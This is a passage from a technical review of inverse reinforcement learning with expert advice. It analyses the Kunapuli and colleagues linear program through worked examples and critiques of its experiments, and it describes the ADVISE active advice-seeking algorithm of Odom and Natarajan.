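Wirth and colleagues consider action preferences more demanding than state preferences because the expert must know each action's expected long-term outcome and compare actions one state at a time. For a state preference, she must still estimate what will follow from each state, but she doesn't have to compare actions. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later review, reaches the same conclusion and adds that state preferences carry more information because they relate different parts of the state space.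 The difficulty depends on the task, however. At a red light, traffic law already settles which turn is acceptable, so the driver can state the rule without working out any consequences. Where no such rule exists, as in the middle of a chess game, recommending a move requires as much foresight as judging the position.

Ranking immediate rewards requires no foresight, but people may find it unnatural because they must ignore everything that happens next. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) illustrates the difficulty with two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not yet hit it. In the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within the clips, so the first clip has the higher total. The authors suspect that most readers prefer the second, because they can see where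 the first car is heading. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), likewise argues that how far behaviour departs from good decision-making explains human preferences better than the rewards within a clip do.

Both papers concern stretches of behaviour rather than single states, but the same confusion can affect reward preferences. An adviser asked to rank a car's situations may well put "fast and close to the wall" near the bottom. If the program treats this as a statement about immediate reward, it will penalise the moment before the crash for its own sake, and the penalty will remain even on a track with foam walls. If the program treats the remark as a state preference, it can penalise the crash instead.

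Wirth and colleagues note that even an accurate ranking of immediate rewards does not determine whether one visit to the best state is worth more than several visits to a slightly worse one. The grid program had to set such trade-offs using the hardness, the bound and the penalty on nonzero rewards, none of which reflects the adviser's opinion of the route. Wirth and colleagues also report that two earlier groups who studied advice from people found feedback about immediate reward difficult to use and recommended feedback about the long-term return.

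The 2013 method also takes more typing, because each action preference applies to only one state. Maclin's coach could attach a condition to a rule to cover every position near the goal at once. Teaching the red-light rule with the 2013 method therefore takes a separate entry for every combination of junction, traffic and speed in which the light is red. Odom and Natarajan object that giving advice about single states is impractical in large domains.

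## What happens when advice and demonstrations disagree

Advice is most useful where the demonstrator made mistakes, and there it contradicts the demonstrations. The combined program allows a demonstration gap $\xi_i$ to be negative, so it can return a reward under which a demonstrated action was a mistake. But it requires every advice margin $\zeta_j$ to be nonnegative, so the preferred option's lead can never fall below the hardness $\delta_j$, however the user sets the weights. Kunapuli and colleagues set $\delta$ to zero in all four of their test domains, so demonstrations could reduce a preferred option to a tie with the avoided one, but not below it.

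The gaps $\xi_i$ and $\zeta_j$ are deliberately allowed to be negative. If both had to be non-negative, and the demonstrator took the main road while the adviser preferred the back street, only rewards under which the two roads tie would fit, and with a positive $\delta$ no reward would fit at all. Komanduru and Honorio describe the problem geometrically. Each comparison gives a point whose coordinates are the numbers that multiply the rewards. Each reward defines a plane through the origin, and the reward fits if all the points lie on one side of the plane or on the plane itself. Advice that directly contradicts a demonstrated choice adds a point on the opposite side of the origin from that choice's point, so both points have to lie on the plane, which means a tie. Komanduru and Honorio conclude that only the zero reward fits when the origin lies well inside the cloud of points, though constant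 rewards, which are equally useless, also fit.

A non-negative $\zeta$ can only tighten a constraint. Kunapuli and colleagues misleadingly compare it to the slack variables of a support vector machine, which loosen constraints. No amount of contrary evidence can break advice with $\delta = 0$, although they call it soft. They also write that the learner can trade off the demonstrator against the expert according to who is more accurate, but the program doesn't measure accuracy, and the user sets the weights beforehand. A small example shows that the weights work in one direction only.

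### Two exits

This example is calculated from the published program and is not one of the paper's experiments. An agent starts in a state with two exits, one to a pit $P$ and one to a goal $G$. The pit and the goal are both absorbing, so an agent that enters either one stays there forever. The discount factor is 0.5 and $r_{\max}$ is 1. The demonstrator takes the exit to the pit.

With $\gamma = 0.5$, the values of the pit and the goal are $2r_P$ and $2r_G$. The only choice that matters is the one at the start, and its demonstration gap is

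$$\xi = 2\,(r_P - r_G).$$

Without advice, raising $r_P$ by one unit adds $2\lambda_t$ to the objective, and the sparsity penalty subtracts 1. Lowering $r_G$ by one unit has the same effect. If $\lambda_t$ exceeds 1/2, the program therefore returns $r_P = 1$ and $r_G = -1$, and an agent that plans with this reward heads for the pit.

Now an adviser says that the goal exit is better, with $\delta = 0$. Let $x = r_G - r_P$ be the goal's lead. The advice margin is $\zeta = 2x$, the demonstration gap is $\xi = -2x$, and the program maximises

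$$-\lVert r \rVert_1 + 2\,(\lambda_a - \lambda_t)\,x \qquad \text{subject to } x \ge 0 .$$

A lead of $x$ adds at least $x$ to the penalty. It improves the objective only if $\lambda_a - \lambda_t$ exceeds 1/2, in which case the program returns the bounds, $r_G = 1$ and $r_P = -1$. If the difference is smaller, the optimal solution is $r = 0$. The correct advice then stops the agent from learning to seek the pit, but the agent still has no reason to choose the goal.

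With the roles swapped, the demonstrator takes the goal exit and the adviser wrongly recommends the pit. The algebra is the same with the two letters exchanged. If $\lambda_a - \lambda_t$ exceeds 1/2, the program returns the adviser's reward, with 1 for the pit and −1 for the goal. Otherwise it returns zero, so no value of $\lambda_t$ gives the goal a positive reward.

Even setting $\lambda_a = 0$ doesn't help, because this weight only controls how much a wider margin improves the objective. The constraint still applies unless someone deletes it. More recordings don't help either, because once the learner has chosen one demonstrated action per state, a thousand recordings of that action have the same effect on the program as one.

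The damage can also spread beyond the state the adviser mentioned, because all states share the same rewards. Suppose there are 100 separate start states, each with an exit to the same pit and an exit to the same goal. The demonstrator chooses the goal from 99 of them and never visits the last, where the adviser mistakenly recommends the pit and the learner uses only her advice. Her advice requires $r_P \ge r_G$ in every state. Unless $\lambda_a$ is large enough to give the pit the higher reward, the program returns zero, and the agent has no reason to seek the goal from any of the 100 states. Kunapuli and colleagues found that wrong advice did more harm than missing advice, as one would expect from such a constraint.

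### Two ways to let the demonstrations win

One remedy is to drop the requirement $\zeta \ge 0$. In the two-exit example, $x$ can then be negative or positive, and the heavier side wins if its weight exceeds the other's by more than 1/2.

| Demonstrator takes | Adviser prefers | $\zeta \ge 0$ | $\lambda_a$ larger by more than 1/2 | Weights within 1/2 of each other | $\lambda_t$ larger by more than 1/2 |
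|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit exit | Goal exit | Kept | Goal | Tie | Tie |
| Goal exit | Pit exit | Kept | Pit | Tie | Tie |
| Pit exit | Goal exit | Dropped | Goal | Tie | Pit |
| Goal exit | Pit exit | Dropped | Pit | Tie | Goal |

The last column shows that dropping the requirement lets good demonstrations overturn bad advice, but also lets bad demonstrations overturn good advice to the same extent. Keeping the requirement makes sense when the adviser is almost never wrong.

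Kunapuli and colleagues mention dropping the requirement that $\zeta \ge 0$, but for a narrower problem, in which the adviser contradicts herself. If she lists two states as both preferred and avoided in one piece of advice, each must be at least as good as the other. The program then gives them equal values if $\delta = 0$ and has no solution if $\delta$ is positive. They suggest that without $\zeta \ge 0$, the program may give one state a higher value. It would do so when the demonstrations support the difference strongly enough, because the margin for this advice shrinks as the two values move apart.

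The other remedy is a negative $\delta$, which the adviser can set separately for each remark. Take the wrong advice again, with $\delta = -1$. The constraint is now

$$2\,(r_P - r_G) \;\ge\; \zeta - 1 ,$$

so the goal's reward may exceed the pit's by up to 0.5. If $\lambda_t$ is larger than $\lambda_a$ by more than 1/2, the program uses all of this allowance, and the agent takes the goal exit. The two values can differ by at most 4 within the bounds, so $\delta = -4$ has the same effect as dropping $\zeta \ge 0$ for this remark.

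Any negative $\delta$ would change the exit in this example, because a planner takes the better option however small its lead. The size of $\delta$ matters more in a realistic task, where small errors in the estimated transition probabilities could erase a lead of 0.005, and an agent would not take a detour to the goal that reduced its return by more than that.

A positive $\delta$ has the opposite effect. With $\delta = 0.4$, the adviser's preferred option must have a reward at least 0.2 higher, whatever the demonstrations show. Kunapuli and colleagues suggest a positive $\delta$ when the program keeps returning rewards that do not distinguish between states. This breaks the tie by letting the advice override the demonstrations, so it is a poor choice when the tie arose because good demonstrations contradicted the adviser.

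Later linear programs allow for error in the demonstrations. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines demonstrations with comparisons between trajectories, and keeps every reward under which the expert's expected return is within a chosen amount of the best possible. The 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues gives each demonstrator a separate allowance, and its guarantees hold only if the allowances are large enough to include the true reward. The same condition applies to $\delta$ in the 2013 program. If an adviser is wrong about two options and $\delta$ allows no deficit, the constraint excludes the true reward regardless of the demonstrations.

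### Right advice about a state, wrong behaviour from it

State preferences can go wrong even when the adviser is right and her advice has plenty of weight, because the program calculates the value of a state as if the demonstrator's policy continued from there, as the mountain pass in the previous section showed. Adding one state to the two-exit example shows which reward results, again calculated from the published program.

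Add a dead end $D$, another absorbing state. The true rewards are 1 for the goal, −1 for the pit and 0 for the dead end and the start. The adviser says that the start is a better place to be than the dead end, which is true, because one can reach the goal from the start. The demonstrator, however, always goes from the start to the pit. The program therefore gives the start the value $r_S + r_P$ and turns the advice into

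$$r_S + r_P - 2\,r_D \;\ge\; \zeta .$$

Under the true rewards, the left side of the constraint is −1, so the program excludes them. Among the remaining rewards, a higher reward for the pit widens the margin. The goal's reward doesn't appear in the constraint because the demonstrator never reaches the goal from the start state.

With $\lambda_t = 0.3$ and no advice, the demonstrations are too weak to outweigh the sparsity penalty, and the program returns zero reward for every state. When the advice is added with $\lambda_s = 0.6$, each unit of reward for the pit adds $2 \times 0.3$ to the objective through the demonstration gap and 0.6 through the advice margin, 1.2 in all, against a penalty of 1. Each unit taken away from the dead end also adds 1.2. For the start and the goal, the gain from a nonzero reward is smaller than the penalty. The program therefore returns 1 for the pit, −1 for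 the dead end and 0 for the other two, so the agent walks into the pit. Without the advice, it would have been indifferent. Raising $\lambda_s$ does not make the pit less attractive, and no value of $\lambda_s$ gives the goal a positive reward.

Advice about the action avoids this. "From the start, take the goal exit rather than the pit exit" compares where the two exits lead, so the constraint doesn't depend on the demonstrator's choice at the start. It is again $2\,(r_G - r_P) \ge \zeta$. With $\lambda_t$ still at 0.3 and $\lambda_a = 0.9$, the program returns a reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the pit.

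The protection covers only one step, because the values after the advised action still follow the demonstrator's policy. Suppose a junction before the start has one road to the start and another to the dead end. Advice at the junction to head for the start compares the values of those two states, so it produces the same harmful constraint as before. The adviser has to give advice about the state where the demonstrator errs. If she recommends the goal exit there, with $\delta = 0$, the pit's reward cannot exceed the goal's.

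State preferences don't always backfire under a bad policy. If the adviser compares the start with the pit itself, the difference in value is $r_S + r_P - 2r_P = r_S - r_P$, and the program widens the margin by lowering the pit's reward. Kunapuli and colleagues gave this safer kind of state advice in Wumpus World, a 5 × 5 grid with four pits, when they ranked the pits below the other squares. Comparisons between two ordinary states are risky because most of each state's value depends on what the demonstrator does next. Preferences between immediate rewards avoid the problem, since they do not involve a policy.

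### What the weights do in practice

Kunapuli and colleagues studied the weights $\lambda_t$ and $\lambda_a$ on the 10 × 10 grid from the previous section, with the same nine action preferences and $\delta = 0$, but with 30 per cent noise in the demonstrator's trajectories. They drew values of both weights between $2^{-5}$ and $2^5$ (about 0.03 to 32). For each learned reward, they recorded how sparse it was and how many moves an agent planning with it needed to reach the goal (nine at best).

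Behaviour changed little when the weights were roughly between 0.5 and 8. Very small weights gave the same reward in every state. Kunapuli and colleagues list two forms of this result, $r = 0$ and a constant reward of $r_{\max}$ or $-r_{\max}$. A dominant sparsity penalty should produce the first. The second is hard to reconcile with the published program, in which $r = 0$ scores higher than any other constant reward when $\delta = 0$.

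The study provides little evidence about conflicts. The advice was correct, and with $\zeta \ge 0$ the noisy trajectories could not have reversed it under any choice of weights. The demonstrator was also mostly right. If noise means choosing an action at random, as it does in the paper's other experiments, a demonstrator with three moves to choose from still made the right one on the diagonal about 80 per cent of the time. The range of good weights might have been much narrower with wrong advice or a demonstrator who was usually wrong. Kunapuli and colleagues call their observations very preliminary and leave the interaction between the weights and $\delta$ to later work.

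The weights in the other tasks were mostly larger. In Sailing, an agent steers a boat across a lake in changing wind, and in Driving, it changes lanes on a highway to avoid slower cars.

| Source | Task | Weight on demonstrations | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunapuli and colleagues | Wumpus World | 1 | 10 |
| Kunapuli and colleagues | Sailing | 10 | 100 |
| Kunapuli and colleagues | Traffic lights, action advice | 100 | 1,000 |
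| Kunapuli and colleagues | Traffic lights, state advice | 10 | 1,000 |
| Kunapuli and colleagues | Driving | 100 | 10 |
| Odom and Natarajan | All tasks | 1,000 | 500 |

One weight in the first row and both weights in every other row lie outside the range that worked well on the grid. The weights in the last two rows favour the demonstrations over the advice. With such weights, correct advice would produce only a tie in the two-exit example, yet both papers report that advice improved performance. Odom and Natarajan even used demonstrators who repeatedly made the same mistakes in certain states.

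One explanation is that these demonstrators were right in many other states. Return to the version with many start states that share one pit and one goal. The demonstrator takes the right exit from $c$ of them and the wrong exit from $w$, and the adviser corrects one of the mistakes. The right and wrong demonstrations partly cancel, and the program rewards the goal if

$$\lambda_a + (c - w)\,\lambda_t \;>\; \tfrac{1}{2} .$$

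With Odom and Natarajan's weights, this holds whenever there are at least as many right choices as wrong ones. If the numbers are equal, $\lambda_t$ drops out and the single remark determines the result. If all ten choices are wrong, one remark needs more than ten times the weight of the demonstrations. Odom and Natarajan also assumed in their experiments that the adviser was always correct, so the rule that demonstrations can never overturn advice could only help them.

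The threshold of 1/2 may not hold in a larger problem, because by the formula it depends on the discount factor and on how many comparisons involve the same rewards. Repeated remarks count separately, since each copy adds its own margin to the objective. In the two-exit example the threshold is $1 - \gamma$, so raising $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1. In the commute, where $\gamma$ is also 0.9, advice to take the back street can overturn the distracted morning only if $\lambda_a$ exceeds $\lambda_t$ by more than 2.5, because the choice of road shifts only 0.4 of a step from the jam to work.

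Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, prove a general version of this for Ng and Russell's program without advice. Their weight multiplies the sparsity penalty, so it corresponds to $1/\lambda_t$, and they show that $r = 0$ is optimal once the weight reaches a critical value that depends on the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the demonstrated policy. The critical value is 2 for the two exits and 0.4 for the commute, which match the thresholds of 0.5 and 2.5 for $\lambda_t$. On a 16 × 16 grid with a complete and correct policy, Zhu and colleagues used a penalty weight of 2, and the reward they recovered led to the right action in 94 per cent of states. In the two-exit example, the same weight equals the critical value, so no other reward improves the program's objective over $r = 0$.

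They recommend searching for a penalty weight just below the critical value, which gives the simplest nonzero reward. On their grid the program took 1.65 seconds to solve, so it is practical to try many weights. Adding advice introduces a second weight, which this search cannot set because a reward that follows bad advice can be just as simple as one that follows good advice. The user needs other evidence about the adviser, such as how often an agent trained on her advice reaches the goal.

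## How much advice given in advance improved on demonstrations alone

In 2013, Kunapuli and colleagues tested their method in four simulated tasks: Wumpus World, Sailing, Traffic Signals and Driving. In each, they compared agents that learned from demonstrations and advice with an agent that used Ng and Russell's program to learn from demonstrations alone. The adviser gave all the advice before learning started. The largest task has 400 states, so the experiments are evidence about small problems only.

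In every run, the learner received some trajectories and solved the linear program for a reward. It then found the best policy for that reward by value iteration, a standard planning method, and the researchers scored how well an agent did with this policy. They repeated this with more and more trajectories and averaged over 20 simulations in Wumpus World and Sailing and over 10 in the other two tasks. They plotted the results without tabulating them, and the only value in their text is a 50 per cent ceiling in Wumpus World, so the other results below are trends.

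| Task | States | Actions | Measure of success | Action statements | State statements | Reward statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wumpus World | 25 | 4 | How often the agent reaches the goal | 8 (32% of states) | 2 | 1 |
| Sailing | 51 | 4 | How often the boat reaches the finish | 23 (45%) | 3 | 3 |
| Traffic Signals | 256 | 16 | Total time that cars wait | 45 (18%) | 2 | None |
| Driving | 400 | 3 | Distance driven | 37 (9%) | 2 | 2 |

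### Results in the four tasks

In Wumpus World, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid one square at a time and dies if it enters one of four pits. The action advice covered eight squares next to the pits and marked moves into a pit as ones to avoid. The state advice gave the goal the highest value and ranked the pits below the other squares, and the reward advice ranked immediate rewards the same way. Without advice, the agent behaved erratically and reached the goal no more than half the time, however many trajectories it received. The advised agents came close to optimal behaviour as the number of trajectories grew, and the agent with state advice needed only a few.

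In Sailing, a boat crosses a lake from waypoint to waypoint while the wind pushes it off course, and it crashes if it leaves the lake. The action advice was to avoid the shore and follow the shortest path, which the adviser worked out as if there were no wind. The state and reward advice was to prefer the middle of the lake to its edges and the finish to everything else. All three kinds of advice improved on demonstrations alone. Here, however, the agent without advice did learn to sail optimally once it had enough trajectories, so advice reduced the number of demonstrations needed without improving the agent's eventual performance.

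Sailing is also the only task in which the adviser knowingly simplified the advice. The shortest path in still air may be the wrong choice in a crosswind, and the program cannot reverse wrong advice. The agent with action advice still did much better than the one without it, so imperfect advice can help.

Traffic Signals has two junctions, one of them near a highway. Each junction has four signal settings, which gives 16 joint actions. The action advice gave highway traffic priority at the nearby junction. The state advice ranked states with one busy approach to each junction first and states with two busy approaches second. Taken literally, this ranks a junction with a queue above an empty one, which makes no sense if the aim is to reduce waiting. Either the published wording is imprecise or the adviser made a mistake that did little harm. Cars waited less with either kind of advice than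 with none, and least with state advice.

In Driving, the agent's car is faster than all the others and has to change lanes to avoid them. Each of the 400 states combines one of four positions for the agent (left lane, right lane, or off the road on either side) with one of ten distances to the nearest car in each lane. The action advice generally favoured the left lane, because the cars in the right lane are slower. The state and reward advice was to return to the highway when the adjacent lane was free. Advised agents drove further than the agent without advice, and this time action advice worked best.

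### State advice against action advice

So state preferences did better than action preferences in three of the four tasks. Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that state advice seems more natural and useful, particularly when demonstrations are very few, and note that it takes fewer statements. But one statement can contain many comparisons. In Wumpus World, the state statement ranking the goal above the 24 other squares contains 24 comparisons, and the one ranking 20 ordinary squares above four pits contains 80. The eight action statements contain 24 to 32 comparisons, if the adviser prefers every move that does not lead into a pit. The two state statements therefore contain at least three times as many comparisons as the eight action statements.

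The two kinds of advice also contained different facts. The state advice identified the goal, while the action advice covered only the squares around the pits, so the learner had to infer the goal from the demonstrations. A fair test of the two forms would express the same knowledge in each. In Traffic Signals, state advice also carried ten times as much weight as action advice, relative to the weight on the demonstrations.

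Differences in content can also explain why Driving showed the opposite result. Its state advice is about getting back onto the road, which doesn't help a driver who is already on the road behind a slow car. That situation makes up most of the task, and the right response depends on where the other cars are, which an action preference can reflect. Kunapuli and colleagues did not test this explanation.

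### Random mistakes by the demonstrator

In Wumpus World and Driving, Kunapuli and colleagues also varied the quality of the demonstrations by having the demonstrator pick a random action 0, 15 or 30 per cent of the time. They gave the learner no advice. Even 15 per cent noise led to worse rewards and behaviour.

This is less surprising given how few noisy demonstrations are free of mistakes. Suppose a route across the grid takes eight moves and only one of the four actions is right at each step. With 15 per cent random actions, the demonstrator errs on about 11 per cent of moves, and only 38 per cent of recorded trips contain no mistake. With 30 per cent random actions, only 13 per cent of trips contain no mistake. A mistake beside a pit also ends the trip, so noisy recordings include fewer visits to squares further along the route.

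Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that advice is particularly useful when demonstrations are noisy. But they ran only the unadvised agents at three noise levels, then compared them with the results of the main experiment, whose noise level they do not give. They call the main experiment's trajectories noisy when describing the set-up, but in the heading above their discussion of the results they call both the trajectories and the advice noise-free. The main results show that good advice can make up for a demonstrator's mistakes only if the trajectories were noisy. Otherwise, they show only that it can make up for a shortage of demonstrations.

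The clearest evidence on noise comes from the 10 × 10 grid. Correct advice led to good behaviour when 30 per cent of the demonstrator's actions were random, and to a usable reward even when all of them were.

### Missing advice and wrong advice

For the opposite test, Kunapuli and colleagues used optimal demonstrations with flawed state advice. They either left out 10 per cent of the states in the preferred or avoided sets, or changed them so that the advice was wrong. In both Wumpus World and Driving, the learner performed reasonably well with missing advice and worse with wrong advice.

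The difference comes from the constraints. If the adviser ranks the pits below all other squares but forgets one pit, the program loses about 20 true comparisons. The remaining constraints still allow the true reward, and the learner can recover some of the lost information from the trajectories because the demonstrator also walks around that pit.

Now suppose she lists all four pits and, by mistake, a safe square next to the goal. The program must then give this square a value no higher than that of any preferred square, even those furthest from the goal. This adds about 20 comparisons, most of them false, and the true reward no longer satisfies the constraints. Trajectories that pass through the square are evidence that it is good, but they can raise its value only to that of the worst preferred square. An adviser who is unsure about a square should therefore leave it out.

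This experiment used better demonstrations than most users can expect. A demonstrator who sometimes walks into the forgotten pit would do less to make up for the omission. Kunapuli and colleagues write that in real life one can expect errors in both trajectories and advice, and that their method is robust to both. But they tested each kind of error separately and report no experiment in which the demonstrator and the adviser both made mistakes.

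### States that nobody demonstrated

Kunapuli and colleagues also left certain states out of the demonstrations in Wumpus World and Driving, to imitate a careful demonstrator who never visits them. One learner received action advice for the missing states. A second assumed that the demonstrator would choose every action there with equal probability, and a third picked one action at random and assumed that the demonstrator favoured it. They report that the learner with advice did significantly better than the other two.

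The result is plausible, since advice is the only real information about a state the demonstrations never visited. But the experiment probably exaggerates the benefit, because the other two learners used invented data for those states. One gave every action equal probability, which can force the program to find a reward under which all actions tie. The other picked an action at random, which is usually wrong, and the program treats it like a demonstrated one. A better comparison would include a learner that drops the demonstration constraints for unvisited states and makes assumptions about the policy there only to calculate values. The experiment shows that advice beats the two guesses, but not how much it would add to a learner of this kind.

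### Advice that comes close to stating the reward

In Wumpus World, the natural reward is positive at the goal, negative in the pits and zero elsewhere. An adviser who can say that "the goal is best and the pits are worst" has almost described this reward already, so they hardly need IRL.

The published program confirms it. Take the two statements as reward preferences with the published weight of 10, and remove the demonstrations altogether. Let $g$ be the reward of the goal, $p$ the reward of each of the four pits and $m$ the reward of each of the 20 ordinary squares. The margin of the first statement is $g - m$ and that of the second is $m - p$. The program therefore maximises

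$$-|g| - 4|p| - 20|m| + 10\,\big[(g - m) + (m - p)\big] .$$

The two $m$ terms in the brackets cancel, so a nonzero $m$ only lowers the objective. Raising $g$ by one unit adds 10 to the objective and subtracts 1, and lowering $p$ by one unit adds 10 and subtracts 4, so both go to their bounds. The solution is $+r_{\max}$ for the goal, $-r_{\max}$ for the pits and 0 for everything else. The published count includes only one reward statement, but one that ranks the goal above the pits gives the same solution.

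An agent that plans with this reward takes a short route to the goal and avoids the pits without having seen any demonstrations. Demonstrations are harder to remove from the version that uses state preferences, because it still needs a policy to calculate values. But that version succeeds with very few trajectories, as one would expect if its performance came mostly from the advice.

In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning to cross a grid with holes, with a simulated adviser rating the cells. When the ratings were fully certain, the agent did slightly better with ratings of only the holes and the goal, 20 per cent of the cells, than with ratings of every cell. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) uses the same kind of advice and explains that rating a cell changes the probability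 of moves into it. The agents in these studies also received a reward from the environment, so the studies do not test IRL, but they suggest that in a grid world, advice about only the cells where a trip ends can replace advice about every cell.

The main comparison did not include a third group of agents with advice alone, so it can't show how much the demonstrations contribute. Fung and his co-authors ran such a test in their earlier work on classifiers, where expert rules without patient data did about as well as patient data without rules. Kunapuli and colleagues compare their Wumpus World result to that line of research but report no such test for the four tasks. The closest they come to one is the random demonstrator on the 10 × 10 grid.

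Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023) tested instructions without demonstrations in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*. Their learner sees only part of its surroundings and treats instructions, written in a formal language, as requirements on the agent's behaviour. In a maze with traps, they told the agent to stay out of the traps with a probability of at least 0.9. The agent mostly stood still, which is the safest way to obey. When they added a penalty for time spent in the maze, it achieved a reward of 47.83, the best possible. An instruction to reach the exit with a probability of at least 0.95 produced a reward of 28.63 on its own and the best possible reward with the time penalty. One instruction and a well-chosen penalty therefore made demonstrations unnecessary in this simple task, but the penalty came from the true reward, so the learner had more information than the instruction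 alone.

Some of the 2013 advice was less complete. The action advice in Wumpus World does not mention the goal, so the agent could learn where to go only from the demonstrations. Its success is therefore better evidence for combining advice with demonstrations than the success of state or reward advice in the same task. The action advice in Sailing, by contrast, recommends moves in 23 of 51 states and so supplies much of the policy directly.

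### A comparison that favoured advice

Kunapuli and colleagues also changed the weight on the demonstrations, $\lambda_t$, between the two groups. They set it to 1,000 in every task without advice and between 1 and 100 with advice. In Wumpus World, the unadvised program weighted the trajectories against the sparsity penalty a thousand times more heavily than the advised program did. At such a high weight, the penalty hardly matters, and the program will assign large rewards even where they widen the gaps only a little, including gaps that come from mistakes. Part of the advised agents' lead may therefore come from a better choice of weight. Running the unadvised program with several weights would have shown whether it does, and Zhu and colleagues later showed that such a search can take little computation.

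The comparison also ignores the time an expert needs to give advice. In a later version of Sailing, the lake is a 5 × 5 grid. If the original was the same size, a direct crossing takes four or five moves, and 23 action statements contain about as many recommended moves as five crossings. The experiment would have to give both learners the same amount of expert time to show whether a user should ask an expert for advice or for more crossings.

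Chance is less of a concern for the main result than for the differences between kinds of advice. If moves in Wumpus World always succeed, an agent with a given policy reaches the goal either every time or never, so a rate of 50 per cent means that 10 of 20 learned rewards worked, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Near-perfect success rates are well outside that range, but the differences between kinds of advice could easily be within it. The results for Traffic Signals and Driving are even less precise because they come from only ten runs. Kunapuli and colleagues call some differences significant without reporting a statistical test.

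The researchers wrote the advice themselves, knowing the tasks, the algorithm and where the learner was likely to fail. The method is meant for domain experts who know nothing about machine learning, but no such experts took part in the four experiments.

### Later evidence

No independent group appears to have repeated the four experiments. The closest to a replication is a 2016 study by Odom and Natarajan, who both worked on the original. They reused Wumpus World, Sailing and Traffic Signals with 100 trials each, and advice again improved on demonstrations alone. But this time the demonstrator made systematic mistakes in certain states, the learner chose which states to ask about, and a simulated expert who was always right gave only action advice. Sailing also had three actions instead of four. The study supports the general finding that correct advice can make up for bad demonstrations,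 but it cannot confirm the size of the original gains or the ranking of state over action advice.

In a short 2015 paper, Odom and Natarajan tested advice in Wumpus World with a demonstrator who acted at random in two key states. An agent that learned from these demonstrations alone won 0.8 per cent of its games, against a ceiling of 50 per cent in the 2013 version of the game. With ten pieces of advice about randomly chosen states, it won 9.9 per cent. In the 2013 version, eight pieces that the researchers placed around the pits led to nearly optimal behaviour. The two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that the benefit depends on where the advice goes as well as how much there is.

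Other researchers have found gains from related kinds of expert knowledge. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* supplements demonstrations with instructions written in a formal language, as Djeumou and colleagues do.

In this 2021 study, agents that learned without instructions performed 57 per cent worse when the demonstrator could see more of the environment than they could, while agents with instructions performed almost as well as before. Instructions also helped when demonstrations were few. But in one pursuit task, Djeumou and colleagues found no improvement, because the reward features they had given the learner could already express the instruction.

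Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked a human expert to name states the agent must pass through, such as the point where a car has to turn before entering a parking space. Their learner needed only a fraction of the demonstrations that standard IRL required. The expert also provided extra demonstrations of the parts where the agent failed, so the saving is not due to the named states alone.

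Two of the 2013 findings are well supported. Correct, well-placed advice improved on a small set of demonstrations in four simulations, and later studies with other methods also support this finding. Wrong advice did more harm than missing advice, which also follows from the mathematics of the program. The evidence is too weak to say that state preferences are better than action preferences, that the method can handle errors from both teachers at once, or that demonstrations and advice together work better than advice alone.

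It is also unclear whether an ordinary expert would place advice as well as the researchers did. Odom and Natarajan doubt it, arguing that an expert who must give all her advice in advance does not know what the learner has already learned from the demonstrations, and may spend her time on broad trends that the trajectories make obvious.

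## Letting the learner choose where to ask for advice

Odom and Natarajan wrote in 2015 that advice given in advance saves the expert from giving many demonstrations, but that she still has the smaller job of working out where advice would help. She may choose the wrong places even if all her advice is true. Suppose a driver stays on the road in every recording but rolls through stop signs. An adviser who hasn't studied the recordings might say "stay on the road", which the demonstrations already make clear, and never mention stop signs.

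Odom and Natarajan therefore let the algorithm choose the questions, as in active learning, where an algorithm picks the examples that an expert should label. An active learner might ask what to do at a yellow light at Seventh Avenue and Broadway, and get a single action as the answer. Odom and Natarajan wanted one question to cover many such junctions, and they let the expert answer with an action preference instead of one action. Their 2015 version asked about one state at a time, while the 2016 version, ADVISE (short for "active advice-seeking"), asks about groups of states.

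### The ADVISE algorithm

ADVISE needs the demonstrations, the list of states and actions, and a budget, which is the number of questions the expert has time to answer.

1. Count how often the demonstrator took each action in each state.
2. Solve the linear program without advice and compute a policy from the resulting reward.
3. Sort the states into groups in which the demonstrator acted similarly.
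4. Score each group by its uncertainty and ask the expert about the group with the highest score.
5. Apply her answer, as an action preference, to every state in the group. Then solve the linear program again and compute a new policy.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the budget runs out.

ADVISE groups the states once, before the first question. Searching for the best set of questions would be infeasible, because any subset of the states could form a group. Wumpus World, with 25 squares, has about 33 million subsets, and the traffic task, with 256 states, has about $10^{77}$. ADVISE avoids this search by forming the groups without considering their uncertainty and ranking them afterwards.

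Odom and Natarajan group the states using k-means, a standard clustering method. They describe each state by the share of times the demonstrator took each action there, so a state in a grid with four moves becomes a list of four numbers. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns each state to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its states and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

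The paper's example is a small grid with the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right. The demonstrator acts correctly almost everywhere but makes mistakes in the three middle squares of the bottom row. Ideally, k-means puts these three squares in one group and ADVISE queries the expert about them early. The expert answers that the agent should prefer right and avoid up, down and left, which corrects the mistakes in all three squares.

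This relies on Odom and Natarajan's assumption that people err systematically, so that a driver who rolls through one stop sign rolls through most of them, and states with the same mistake are grouped together. But k-means groups states only by what the demonstrator did. If the demonstrator mistakenly goes up in the three bottom squares, those squares stand out, because going up is never right in this grid. If the demonstrator pushes down against the bottom wall instead, they look exactly like the squares higher up where moving down is correct. The two sets of squares may then be grouped together, and an expert who gives the best answer for most of the group would recommend moving down. The linear program would enforce this advice in the three bottom squares too, and no demonstration could override it.

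States that the demonstrator never visited cause a similar problem. Odom and Natarajan suggest Laplace smoothing, which in its simplest form adds one imaginary observation of every action to each state's counts. All unvisited states then have the same action frequencies, so k-means groups them together wherever they are on the map, even though they may need different advice.

### Scoring the groups

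The uncertainty of a state $s$ combines two numbers:

$$U(s) = w_p F(s) + (1 - w_p)\, G(s).$$

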